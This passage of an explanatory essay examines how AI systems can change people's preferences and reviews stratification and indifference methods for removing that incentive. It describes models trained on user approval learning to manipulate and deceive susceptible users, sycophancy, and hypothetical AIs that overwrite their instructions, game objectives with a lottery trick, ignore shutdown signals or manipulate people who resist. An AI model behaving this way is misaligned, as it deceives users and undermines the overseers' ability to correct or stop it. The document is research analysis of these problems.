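| Intention | Making amends, using the chatbot again (Cheng and colleagues) | Straight after one exchange |
| Behaviour | Donations (Hackenburg and colleagues) | About 4.5 months later, no longer detectable |
| | Following conservative accounts (Gauthier and colleagues) | After the seven weeks |
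| Closest to preference | Desire for AI companionship (Kirk and colleagues) | End of the four weeks |

The experiments leave little doubt that AI changes what people believe, say and do. But the evidence for the arrow from A to W comes mainly from the last row, where a change in belief could explain at least part of the effect.

### Do trained systems exploit the link?

An AI that can change people's preferences may have nothing to gain by doing so. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran an early test of whether training leads a system to try. They used reinforcement learning to train language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to target them and behave well with everyone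 else. Additional safety training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't show how real people would have responded.

Later work has looked at models that real people use. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 of them and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of disputes taken from an online forum where members had judged that user to be in the wrong. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how much they seek a relationship with the user, and found that scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model scores about 0.3 on their scale from cold to warm, and people found chatbots most appealing and grew most attached to them at about 0.5.

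Both groups suspect that training on user approval is partly responsible. Developers usually collect ratings after single conversations, when a warm chatbot has its greatest advantage. This explanation is plausible, but neither group tested it by training models with and without such ratings. A model that flatters people because they enjoy it is exploiting a preference they already have. To exploit the arrow from A to W, it would have to earn more approval by making people want flattery. Kirk and colleagues found that people who were sadder when conversations ended also wanted more AI companionship in future, which hints at such a loop but is only a correlation.

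### What the designs leave open

Among these chatbot experiments, only the persuasion study followed people for months after their last contact with the AI, and by then its effects had shrunk or disappeared. But most of its participants had talked to a persuader for minutes, while many people talk to chatbots every day. In the companionship experiments, twenty conversations had a different effect from one, which suggests that repetition matters. These experiments don't show how long the effect of a month's conversations lasts, because the researchers took their final measurements when the month ended.

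The participants were mostly British or American volunteers from survey panels and knew they were taking part in research. The systems also differ from those in use now. The companion chatbot ran on Llama 3.1, a much smaller model than the leading ones, and X has had three years to change its algorithm since the summer of 2023.

It is even harder to tell whether AI changes people's deepest values. The outcome most like a lasting commitment was party identification, and a different feed did not detectably change it. But seven weeks is a short time to change a loyalty that someone may have held for decades, and changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

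A better experiment would give everyone the same facts before asking them to choose, so that differences in belief could not explain the result. It would also include a group without AI and test people's choices in a new setting months later. Even that experiment would yield only P(W | do(a)) and would not identify the people whose preferences the AI had changed.

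## Explaining preferences by underlying dispositions

An experiment can show how many people prefer the piano after each action, but not why autoplay converts one pianist and leaves another unmoved. Perhaps the two already differed in some lasting way before the assistant did anything. Call this lasting feature a disposition, F. A person's preference then depends on their disposition and their circumstances:

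W = g(F, circumstances)

By assumption, the AI's action can change the circumstances but not the disposition F, so every change of preference comes from a change in circumstances.

In the worked example, the three response types are three values of F: f1 describes the 40% who hold u under every action, f2 the 30% who hold u unless the action is autoplay, and f3 the 30% who hold v under every action. The assistant's action is the only circumstance, so g(f2, ∅) = u and g(f2, autoplay) = v. Statisticians also use response types to estimate counterfactuals.

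The earlier drift fits into the same equation if time counts as a circumstance. At the start, only 10% of people held v. If nobody moved the other way, f3 consists of that 10% and another 20% who were disposed to lose interest in the piano with age. F then needs four values instead of three.

The strategy is attractive for AI alignment because an AI has nothing to gain from trying to influence F if F is beyond its reach. An AI that served F directly might therefore not try to influence W. But it could serve F only if F implied something about which outcomes are better for the person, and f2 doesn't. f2 is a rule for which preference forms when, and it doesn't rank the piano above series or series above the piano. Some versions of the strategy make F a ranking of outcomes, while others make it only a rule like f2.

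### Fixed tastes and consumption capital

In economics, Stigler and Becker (1977) put forward the boldest version of this idea in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people, comparing them to the Rocky Mountains. When people behave differently, they argued, economists should look for differences in prices and incomes, including prices that are never posted.

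These hidden prices arise because, in the model, people don't get utility directly from what they buy. They combine goods with time and skill to produce what they really want, such as the appreciation of music:

U = U(M, Z)

M(j) = M(t(j), S(j))

S(j) = h(M(j−1), M(j−2), …, E(j))

Here M is music appreciation, Z is everything else the person enjoys, t(j) is the time they spend on music in period j, and E is their education. S is their "consumption capital", the skill they have built up by listening, which changes while U stays fixed.

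Suppose an hour of listening to music gives a beginner one unit of appreciation and an experienced listener two. Experience then cuts the time needed for a unit from 60 minutes to 30. If a listener who used to get 10 units a week now gets 30, their listening time rises from 10 hours to 15, and their friends will say that they have come to love music. If they get only 15 units, their listening time falls to 7.5 hours, even though they appreciate more music than before. Which happens depends on how strongly the person responds to needing less time per unit.

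In harmful addiction, by contrast, past consumption reduces the capital. Stigler and Becker describe heroin as an input to a commodity they call euphoria. If a dose that once produced one unit of euphoria now produces half a unit, a user may cut back from 10 units of euphoria to 8 and still need 16 doses instead of 10. The user takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, even though their tastes haven't changed. "Harmful" refers only to this loss of capital. In the model, someone who correctly foresees the consequences and still uses heroin is better off than if the authorities prevented them.

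They treat advertising in a similar way. Suppose a household gets g units of a commodity, such as prestige, from each item it buys at price p. Each unit then costs p/g. If an advertisement convinces the household that a £100 necklace provides two units of prestige instead of one, the price of a unit falls from £100 to £50 and the household may buy more. Demand changes in the same way whether the household's belief is true or false, and its taste for prestige stays the same.

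Becker and Kevin Murphy developed the addiction model further in 1988. Utility at each moment is u(c, S, y), where c is consumption of the addictive good, y is consumption of everything else and S is a stock of past consumption that gradually wears off. A good is addictive if a larger stock makes the next dose more desirable. They derived that addicts should respond less to a temporary price change than to a permanent one, and that people can end a strong addiction only by quitting abruptly. In *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker (1996) added a stock of social capital to cover influences such as peer pressure.

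Applied strictly, this approach would not allow three values of F in the worked example, because everybody has the same tastes. The response types would be differences in capital. People in f1 might have played the piano for years, while autoplay gives people in f2 enough knowledge of the characters and plots to make series more rewarding than the piano. The stable part of this model does rank outcomes but, like the single fixed preference described earlier, it ranks autoplay first. The argument about heroin users can't justify this ranking, because it depends on people foreseeing what they are getting into. The assistant built up the pianists' series capital without them deciding to acquire it.

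### The properties a person focuses on

Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, keep something more abstract fixed. In their model, people judge options by whichever properties happen to matter to them at the time. Someone who used to choose food for its rich taste may, after suffering from gallstones, care only about whether it is healthy. The properties that matter to a person at a given time make up their motivational state, M. A weighing relation, written ≥, ranks combinations of properties and stays the same when M changes. It determines the person's preferences in every state:

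x is at least as good as y in state M if and only if {properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

In one of their examples, a person choosing cakes ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", then neither. If both properties matter to them, they prefer a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet one that isn't healthy. If only sweetness matters, they prefer the sweet one.

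The same model can reproduce both preferences in the worked example. Suppose lessons build a skill but are tiring, series are gripping but waste the evening, and doing nothing has none of these properties. The weighing relation ranks "builds a skill" and "gripping" above having no relevant properties, and "tiring" and "wastes the evening" below. People in f2 who think about skill and waste rank lessons first, doing nothing second and series last, as u does. If autoplay makes them think about excitement and effort instead, they reverse the order, as v does.

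If the person had all four properties in mind, their preference would depend on whether "builds a skill but tiring" outweighs "gripping but wastes the evening", and neither u nor v settles that. Dietrich and List note that a person's preferences determine the weighing relation only for combinations that the person compares in some possible motivational state. If nobody can keep all four properties in mind at once, no preference they could form would settle the question.

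The weighing relation also has two possible readings. On the thinner reading, it describes what a person is disposed to prefer in each state, so it gives an AI no more guidance than f2 does. On the richer reading, it expresses the person's judgements about which combinations are better, and an AI might reasonably try to serve those judgements.

### Personality and layers of preference

Armstrong used a simpler split while he was developing stratification, his method of scoring actions by the preference that would have formed under the default policy. He imagined people who write down whether an AI should maximise u or v and who may later change their minds. If they would change their minds whatever the AI did, the change causes no special problem. But they might change them because they see the AI behaving badly, and then the change is an effect of the AI's action. Armstrong therefore split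 it into two causes, the action and what he called the fundamentals of human personalities:

action → change of mind ← fundamentals

No arrow runs from the action to the fundamentals, so the AI can hold beliefs about them that its action doesn't change. The split doesn't fix stratification, which still uses only the preferences those fundamentals would have led to under the default policy. Like f2, the fundamentals only help determine which preference a person forms, and don't rank anything themselves.

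Kanwal and Tran don't set aside a permanently fixed part. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. All four belong to a preference state θ, which evolves together with the state of the world x and the person's beliefs b:

(x(t+1), θ(t+1), b(t+1)) ~ P( · | x(t), θ(t), b(t), a(t), m(t))

The AI's action is a(t), and the interface design is m(t). Values usually change more slowly than wants, so they can serve as F for a while, but the equation allows them to change too.

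In place of a fixed F, Kanwal and Tran restrict what an AI may do to θ. Two of the restrictions concern conflict and regret:

J_coh = Σ γ^t D_coh(θ(t), s(t)) ≤ ε_coh

J_refl = D_refl(τ; θ(T)) ≤ ε_refl

D_coh measures how much the layers disagree in the situation s(t), and γ sets how much weight later conflict gets. D_refl measures how much the person, looking back with their final preferences, would prefer that the whole course of events τ had gone differently. The two values of ε limit how much conflict and regret the AI may cause.

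Suppose autoplay has changed someone's wants to v while their identity is still that of a pianist. One possible measure of the conflict between two layers is the share of option pairs that they rank in opposite ways. Lessons, series and doing nothing form three pairs, and the person's wants and identity disagree about all three, so the conflict is at its maximum. The assistant could reduce it by restoring the old wants or by changing the identity to match the new ones. If it changed the identity, the person would not regret the evenings at the piano they had missed. Kanwal and Tran describe coherence as bringing everyday goals back into line with deeper commitments, but their formula measures only the amount of conflict, so it permits either solution.

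A third restriction would have to prevent the conversion, by limiting how far the person's expected preferences may move from where a baseline policy would have left them, both at each step and in total. If the baseline is to do nothing, autoplay lowers the share holding u from 0.7 to 0.4, a distance of 0.3, and a limit of 0.2 would forbid it. Like other comparisons of averages, the restriction would miss changes that cancel out. Kanwal and Tran also warn that doing nothing is a poor baseline for people whose existing preferences involve addiction or violence. They leave the baseline, the limits and the measures of conflict and regret for others to choose.

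### Preference, belief, satiation and mood

Suppose a pianist turns down tonight's lesson. She may have heard that the teacher is no good, or have already played for four hours, or be in a bad mood. Few people would say that she no longer prefers the piano, yet a system that learned from her answer might record a lower value for lessons in all three cases.

For this reason, Carroll and colleagues prefer the term "cognitive state", which includes anything internal to a person that affects how they evaluate what the AI does. Methods that learn rewards from human feedback don't separate preferences from beliefs, emotions and biases, so they may infer, for example, that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever a state-of-the-art learning method would infer about how that person currently evaluates outcomes.

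By this definition, a person's reward function could become more stable because engineers had improved their software. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is not fully satisfying. They would rather not count it as a reward change when someone doesn't want breakfast because they have just eaten, or when someone changes their mind about an AI's behaviour because they have learnt something about the world. But they doubt that anyone can separate all these factors from preferences in practice. Kanwal and Tran instead treat beliefs as a separate variable, but list hunger and arousal among the things that make preferences change.

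One can draw the line by describing the options more fully. The tired pianist may have always ranked "piano when rested" above a quiet evening and "piano when tired" below it. If she still does, the option in front of her has changed but her ranking hasn't. The same method works for her opinion of the teacher, since she can rank lessons with a good teacher separately from lessons with a bad one.

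Dietrich and List doubt that this can account for every change of preference. If all changes came from learning which detailed option is on offer, people would have to revise their preferences by Bayes's rule. A possibility they had been unaware of could never influence them, because they would already have to have given it some probability. They would also have to be consistent over time, but people whose motivational state changes between decisions may not be.

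The move is also too permissive. A modeller could add "series, once autoplay has got you hooked" to the list of options, and people in f2 would again have one fixed preference. For the word "preference" to mean anything, the modeller has to decide which descriptions count as different options, and that decision already settles much of what counts as a preference change.

The boundary affects what an AI gets credit for. Suppose a chatbot falsely convinces the pianist that she will never play well. Carroll and colleagues suggest that an objective could be based on what she would think of outcomes if her beliefs were correct, so the chatbot would gain nothing by deceiving her. Correcting for a mood seems harder, because there is no correct mood to substitute.

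### Can the equation fit any behaviour?

The equation W = g(F, circumstances) always has a solution, because a modeller can define F as the list of preferences a person would form, one for each circumstance. With two possible preferences and three actions there are 2³ = 8 possible lists, and with ten circumstances there are 1,024. If the modeller picks the list after seeing what the person does, no behaviour can count against it.

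An article in Mises Daily, a publication on free-market economics, objects that Stigler and Becker merely define changes in taste out of existence by relabelling them as changes in consumption capital. In its example, someone liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla now, and most people would say that this person's tastes have changed.

Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody can prove their thesis directly and asked readers to judge it by how much it explains. They also used it to predict that a tax on a harmfully addictive good would have little effect on how much addicts use, while a tax on a beneficially addictive one would reduce use considerably. An economist who said only that heroin users' tastes had changed would have no reason to expect this difference. The prediction shows that the theory is not empty, but it doesn't show that tastes are fixed, because a model with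 changing tastes could include the same demand responses to price.

Dietrich and List face the same objection and answer it in more detail. Their model makes definite predictions once a researcher specifies which motivational states are possible, which circumstances produce each state, and how the person weighs properties. Restricting even one of these can be enough. For instance, if at most three properties can matter at a time, nobody can sort options into more than 2³ = 8 levels of preference, and a person who reliably distinguished nine levels would refute the hypothesis.

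The worked example also makes the testable assumption that five of the eight possible response types have no members, including the type that takes up the piano only after lessons. If a randomised trial found that more than 70% of people held u after lessons, the example would be wrong.

### When the disposition changes

People's dispositions may change. Kanwal and Tran cite long-running surveys in which core values differ between generations, apparently because people grew up under different economic conditions. They also cite evidence that personality changes during adulthood. A tutor or companion that a child talks to for ten years could plausibly help form the values they hold as an adult.

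Such a change can be hard to notice. Suppose that, before the assistant decides, a feed of short videos has moved 10% of all users from f1 to f2. These people still hold u if the assistant does nothing and after lessons, so the share holding u stays at 70% in both cases. But autoplay would now leave only 30% of people holding u, rather than 40%. The videos have made some people easier to convert without changing anyone's current preference.

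A modeller could add another level, so that F itself depends on experience and some deeper disposition. But an AI might influence the deeper disposition too. The regress ends only at something that no AI can influence, such as a person's genes, and we can infer little from genes about how someone should spend an evening. The other option is to treat F as fixed for a limited time, which seems reasonable for an assistant that someone uses for a few evenings, but much less so for one they use for decades.

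Dietrich and List still face the problem after moving to weighing relations. They say that forming preferences includes taking on a weighing relation, but their model describes only what happens once a person has one.

### Behaviour does not reveal how a person plans

Even if F never changes and an observer knows exactly what a person would do in every circumstance, the observer may still not know what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function says what the person values. The planner turns it into a policy π, which specifies what they do in every situation, and it contains all of the person's rationality and biases:

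p(R) = π

An observer sees only π. In the smallest interesting case, a woman can either play the piano or watch series, and she prefers one of the two. There are four possible planners:

| Planner | If she prefers the piano | If she prefers series |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Plays | Watches |
| Perverse | Watches | Plays |
| Always watches | Watches | Watches |
| Always plays | Plays | Plays |

She watches series. Four of the eight combinations of planner and preference fit this behaviour, and she prefers the piano in two of those four. An observer who first considered all eight equally likely still can't tell whether she prefers the piano. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because she would keep watching series under all four combinations. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is also behaviour produced by the planner.

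For any policy π, the general proof uses a planner p that outputs π whatever the reward. Then p(R) = π for every reward function R, so every reward function fits every possible pattern of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever an AI does for the person, some reward function makes its loss, compared with the best it could have done, at least half the worst possible loss.

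When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Computing the policy from such a pair takes only one more short step, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But some absurd pairs are almost as simple as the policy, because a program that contains the policy needs only a few extra lines to produce them. One combines a reward of 0 for everything, as if the person wanted nothing, with a planner that outputs the policy anyway. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person does with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward.

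A sensible account of a person would probably need a longer program, because it has to describe all their biases. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner has to reproduce such details. Deciding which of them are mistakes requires information that isn't in the behaviour, and people from different cultures judge differently.

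Simplicity also fails to distinguish a preference from its opposite. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with a reward R what p would do with −R. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

In the table, this changes the description from a rational woman who prefers series to a perverse one who prefers the piano, and adds only two minus signs.

The claims about simplicity are weaker than the first theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like changing a sign take little code. They also only conjecture that sensible accounts are more complex. But the result about opposites doesn't depend on that conjecture, and it is enough by itself to show that simplicity can't identify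 what a person wants.

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates the problem as H(R, p) > H(π), where H measures uncertainty. There is more uncertainty about the reward R and the planner p together than about the policy π, so knowing the policy is not enough to determine both. The paper assumes that someone who knew the planner as well as the policy could work out the preferences. That is true of the rational and perverse planners in the table, but not of the other two, which produce the same policy whatever the woman prefers.

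The theorem also applies to people in f2. They may be rational throughout, with autoplay changing what they want, or they may want to play the piano all along, with autoplay overriding their ability to act on that desire. Both explanations predict the same behaviour under every action, so an assistant could not determine which is right even with complete knowledge of F. Autoplay loses 6 points compared with lessons when judged by u, but nothing when judged by a reward function that values the piano before autoplay and series afterwards.

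Armstrong and Mindermann add that an AI that gives most of its probability to the second account may still act on the first. Suppose autoplay is worth 10 under the first account and 0 under the second, while lessons are worth 6 under both. Autoplay then has the higher expected value only if the AI gives the first account a probability above 60%. But if the AI could instil a preference that valued series at 1,000, any probability above 0.6% would be enough.

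Armstrong and Mindermann still see a way to learn people's preferences. People constantly judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. Behaviour alone can't justify these judgements, so people must share assumptions about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose building a minimal set into the AI. No amount of observation could confirm the assumptions, so developers would have to defend them on other grounds.

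The process by which a person decides is another source of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. Bob has been betting so confidently that he may hold the one hand that beats hers. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. She calls in both cases, but if she ran on computer code, an observer could check whether her chances were estimated from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. The observer would need to know what each variable in the code stood for, and the parts of a human brain aren't labelled in that way.

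## Stratification: judging actions by the preferences a person would have had without the AI

Behaviour alone can't determine what people want, so an AI's designers have to pick something that does, such as a written instruction or the answer to a question. The AI may be able to change that instruction or answer. Armstrong's stratification removes the gain from doing so by scoring every action by the preference that would have formed under the default policy ∅, even when the action leads to a different preference.

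### The utility function on the paper

Armstrong's example, in *Simplified explanation of stratification*, is an AI that has to maximise a utility function W but doesn't know whether W is u or v. People have written the answer on a piece of paper, and in an hour the AI will look at it. Let I_u be 1 if the AI then finds u on the paper and 0 if it finds v, and let I_v = 1 − I_u. The AI maximises

W = I_u × u + I_v × v

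This objective depends on what is on the paper in an hour, however it got there. Call the present text W0, the text in an hour W1 and the AI's action A. The graph is

W0 → W1 → W

A → W1

If the AI does nothing, W1 is the same as W0. If it overwrites the paper, W1 no longer depends on W0 at all.

In the worked example, the best action under u is lessons, worth 6, and the best under v is autoplay, worth 10. If the paper is equally likely to have u or v written on it, an AI that waits, reads and obeys can expect 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8. An AI that writes v on the paper and then autoplays series gets 10 whatever people had written. Armstrong concluded that the AI will generally overwrite the paper, because one of the two utilities will be easier to satisfy than the other.

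### The score

Stratification replaces the AI's objective with

S(a) = P(W = u | do(∅)) × E(u | a, in worlds where ∅ yields u) + P(W = v | do(∅)) × E(v | a, in worlds where ∅ yields v)

The calculation for the u half goes as follows.

1. Set the action to ∅ and suppose that W comes out as u.
2. Work out what this implies about every variable that is not an effect of the action. Discard whatever it implies about the others.
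3. Replace ∅ with a, recompute the effects of the action, and value the outcome by u.

The v half works the same way. These steps are nearly Pearl's procedure for computing a counterfactual, except that they start from what would happen under ∅ rather than from an observation.

In the paper example, W0 = u and W1 = u both hold under ∅, but the second step keeps W0 = u and discards W1 = u. The action affects W1, so holding W1 = u fixed would mean supposing that the AI had written v on the paper and that u was still there.

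A reader, jessicata, asked Armstrong how the AI could calculate an expected value for u after discarding the effects of its action, since u seemed to be one of those effects. Armstrong replied that only the choice of u is an effect. The function u is a way of valuing worlds, and the AI can apply it to any world, including one where people chose v.

Now suppose the AI writes v on the paper, reads it an hour later and autoplays series. Autoplaying is worth 0 in worlds where ∅ yields u and 10 in worlds where ∅ yields v. The score is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, compared with 8 for leaving the paper alone. Overwriting can't raise the score, because neither the probabilities nor the choice between u and v depends on W1. Here it lowers the score, because the AI then follows v even in worlds where ∅ yields u.

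These steps require all the randomness to sit in the noise terms. Armstrong ran into the difficulty in *Causal graphs and counterfactuals*, with two variables A and B that can each be 0 or 1 and that agree 75% of the time. Given that B is 0 when A is 0, what would B have been if A had been 1? Perhaps B copies A with probability 75% and reverses it with probability 25%. Only copying turns a 0 into a 0, so B would have been 1. Or perhaps B copies A half the time and otherwise takes a fixed value, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The observed 0 could then have come from copying or from the fixed 0, and B would have been 1 with probability only 2/3. No experiment on A and B can distinguish these mechanisms, so the modeller has to write one of them into the equations. (Statisticians meet the same obstacle in principal stratification, which groups people by response type.)

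### The worked example

Under ∅, 70% of people hold u and 30% hold v. These shares now apply to every action.

| Action | Naive score | Stratified score |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons | 4.5 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5 |
| Autoplay | 6 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| Nothing | 2 | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 2 |

The assistant now books lessons. Autoplay loses the 3 points it gained by turning pianists into viewers. The scores for booking lessons and doing nothing stay the same because neither changes anyone's preference.

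An assistant that could tell the two groups apart would score higher still. It could book lessons for everyone who would hold u under ∅ and autoplay series for everyone who would hold v, scoring 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2. The assistant therefore has a reason to find out what people would have preferred without it, which Armstrong counted as an advantage over methods that only make an AI indifferent.

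Stratification removes the incentive to convert people, but it doesn't forbid or penalize conversion. If autoplay were worth more than 15 to people who hold v, it would beat lessons again, since 0.3 × 15 = 4.5. The assistant would then choose autoplay for the sake of the 30% who would have been viewers anyway, and would convert another 30% as a side effect.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* suggests a measure that could serve as a penalty. The measure is the value of users' choices under the preferences the recommender has induced, minus the value of the same choices under a set of "safe" preferences. If the safe preferences are those under ∅, this is the naive score minus the stratified score, which is 3 for autoplay and 0 for lessons. Subtracting the measure once from the naive score gives the stratified score, and subtracting it twice would count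 the conversion as a harm in itself.

### The lottery ticket

An AI's designers could try something that looks almost the same. They could hold the probabilities of u and v at their values under ∅, but value each utility in the worlds where people actually end up choosing it:

P(W = u | do(∅)) × E(u | a, W = u after a) + P(W = v | do(∅)) × E(v | a, W = v after a)

*Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* (Armstrong, 2017) shows how an AI could exploit this with a lottery ticket. People will choose utility u or v with equal probability. The ticket wins with probability 0.1, and the AI can use the prize money to raise whichever utility people have chosen to 1. Without the money, u stays at 0 and v at 0.5. If the AI doesn't influence the choice, its expected utility is 0.1 if people choose u and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 if they choose v, which averages to 0.325.

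But suppose the AI arranges for people to choose u if the ticket wins and v if it loses. People then choose u only in worlds with the prize money, where u is worth 1, and v only in the others, where v is worth 0.5. The formula still gives u and v a weight of one half each, so the score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, although the ticket is no more likely to win. As Armstrong notes in *The best value indifference method (so far)*, an AI with such an objective behaves as if it had a large chance of winning.

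Stratification groups worlds by what people would have chosen under ∅, and that choice is independent of whether the ticket wins. The ticket therefore wins in 10% of the worlds in each group, whatever the AI does.

| Worlds where ∅ yields | Ticket wins (10%) | Ticket loses (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | u is worth 1 | u is worth 0 | 0.1 |
| v | v is worth 0.5, because the AI spends the money on u | v is worth 0.5 | 0.5 |

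The score is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is worse than the 0.325 the AI could expect by leaving people alone. The loss comes from the winning tickets in the second row. People there would have chosen v, and the AI could have raised v to 1, but its trick has committed it to u.

Armstrong compares this with a different action, which raises u to 1 in every world and leaves v at 0.5, while the probability that people choose u happens to fall to 0.1. The final figures are the same in both cases: people choose u 10% of the time, u is worth 1 when they do, and v is worth 0.5 when they don't. But the second action's stratified score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. It deserves a higher score than the lottery trick, which only moved people's choices around, because it made things better by the standard of u in the worlds where people would have chosen u.

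### Strategies instead of single actions

So far, the score has treated the AI's action as a single choice, but an assistant usually acts, observes something and acts again. A commenter on *Simplified explanation of stratification* proposed scoring whole strategies, which specify what the AI does after each thing it might observe:

P(W0 = u) × E(u | W0 = u, do(strategy)) + P(W0 = v) × E(v | W0 = v, do(strategy))

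The commenter described this as ordinary expected utility with the assumption built in that the AI can't change W0.

Asking a question has value only as part of a strategy that uses the answer. Suppose the assistant asks each person whether they would like piano or series, and acts on the answer. If people report their counterfactual preference correctly 80% of the time, this strategy scores 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8 for those who would hold u and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 for those who would hold v. The overall score is 0.7 × 4.8 + 0.3 × 8.2 = 5.82, so asking beats booking lessons for everybody.

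The formula omits ∅, which works if someone has already identified W0 as the variable to protect. A reply pointed out that the AI can tell W0 is special only because W0 determines W under ∅. Under another action, W might depend on people's later second thoughts, and after an overwrite it would depend on neither W0 nor those second thoughts. The definition therefore needs ∅, which lets the AI work out for itself which variables matter. The commenter suggested that people could also identify these variables from observational data, or with a richer method that separates the causes they want to preserve from those they regard as interference.

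The commenter also offered a version with ∅, in which P(W1 = u | do(∅)) multiplies the value of u given W1 = u and the chosen strategy. This version works only if W1 means the text that would have been on the paper under ∅. If W1 means the text on the paper after the AI has carried out its strategy, this is the same formula that the lottery trick defeats.

### When people change their minds

If people write u on the paper but would later come to want v whatever the AI did, stratification judges actions by v. In the worked example, 90% of people hold u at the start, but the method uses the 70% who would still hold it under ∅ when the assistant decides. It favours lessons, but would favour autoplay if that share fell below 60%.

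The method fails when people change their minds because of something the AI did. Suppose the utility function on the paper counts hours of piano practice, so the AI books lessons at five in the morning. People cross out this function and write a better version that also counts sleep. Under ∅ there would have been no early lessons to wake them, so the old version would still be on the paper. The probability of the better version under ∅ is therefore 0, so the AI keeps booking lessons at five.

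If the original text had accurately recorded what people wanted, dawn lessons would have scored badly under it and the AI wouldn't have booked them. The failure therefore matters most when the record is wrong, which is also when people most need to correct it.

Shutting an AI down is also a way of correcting it. In the comments on Armstrong's 2017 post, jessicata pointed out that people would rarely shut down an AI that did nothing. But suppose that only impatient people would. A stratified AI then has to find out whether the people it is dealing with are impatient, and shut down if they are. Their reactions to what it actually does matter only as evidence of how patient they are. From this, jessicata concluded that the AI will ignore the shutdown signal in some cases, and Armstrong agreed.

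Suppose 10% of people are impatient. If everyone presses the off button on seeing the AI misbehave, a press reveals nothing about patience, and the chance that a person who presses it is impatient stays at 10%. If all of the impatient people but only half of the patient people press it, the chance rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%. So when people press the off button because an AI alarms them, they may barely change its estimate of whether it should turn off.

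Armstrong also acknowledged that the AI has no reason to preserve the mechanism by which people choose between u and v, because it only has to learn what they would have chosen. The AI is also not reflectively stable, meaning that it might want to change its own design. It scores its present actions by the utility that ∅ would have led to, but its later self will follow whatever utility people have actually set. If the two differ, the present AI would gain by making its later self ignore people's choice. Armstrong thought that extra rewards could compensate for this. An AI that committed to a whole strategy at the beginning would avoid the conflict, but it would also be committed to ignoring the corrections.

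Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, accept this limit. They say the method is of no use where people need control over the AI in the actual world, and they offer another method for that. It ties the AI's reward to events that the AI can't influence and can't distinguish from people's real decisions. In an early version, a rare physical fault presses the button or jams it, and the AI's reward depends only on what happens in those cases. The AI can't tell a human press from a fault, so it obeys both, but it plans as if people would never press the button themselves. In *The best value indifference method (so far)*, Armstrong pointed out that people who press the button and find it jammed will resist, and that the AI would not expect this and might then manipulate them to prevent it.

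### Why dispositions do not help

Perhaps the AI could take account of a correction by looking at the disposition behind it. Suppose it knows each person's disposition F and the rule g that turns dispositions and circumstances into preferences. The score in the worked example becomes

S(a) = Σ P(F = f) × (worth of a to someone with the preference g(f, ∅))

For lessons, this is still 0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5, because dispositions affect the result only through the preferences they would produce under ∅.

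A fourth type, f4, covers people who hold u if the assistant does nothing, and switch to v if they see it behave badly. Under ∅ they see no bad behaviour, so g(f4, ∅) = u. An assistant that was certain someone belonged to f4, and had watched them switch to v, would still serve u.

The designers could instead use the preference that the disposition produces after the action, g(f, a). The assistant would then respect the corrections of people in f4. But this is the naive score again, so the assistant would also count the converted pianists in f2 as satisfied viewers. The equations for f2 and f4 have the same form, since both give u under ∅ and v after something the assistant did. Armstrong suspected that the causal graph alone can't show which of these changes is learning and which is manipulation.

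### What "without the AI" means

Armstrong and O'Rourke call the method the policy counterfactual, and *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes a closely related proposal as running a "policy baseline". Both names emphasize the default policy, and much depends on which default policy the designers choose.

One commenter on *Simplified explanation of stratification* asked what would happen if the default, ∅, meant that the AI produced no output, while another thought of it as the AI turning itself off. Armstrong considered using an earlier event that would have prevented anyone from turning the AI on, such as a power cut on the day of its launch. This would help if an AI had trouble reasoning about what would follow if its own program chose differently. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses a default of this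 kind in a variant of the paper example. The AI's instruction is to maximise the reward that people would have put in an envelope in an hour's time if they had not turned the AI on. The later theory of uninfluenceable learning generalises this instruction.

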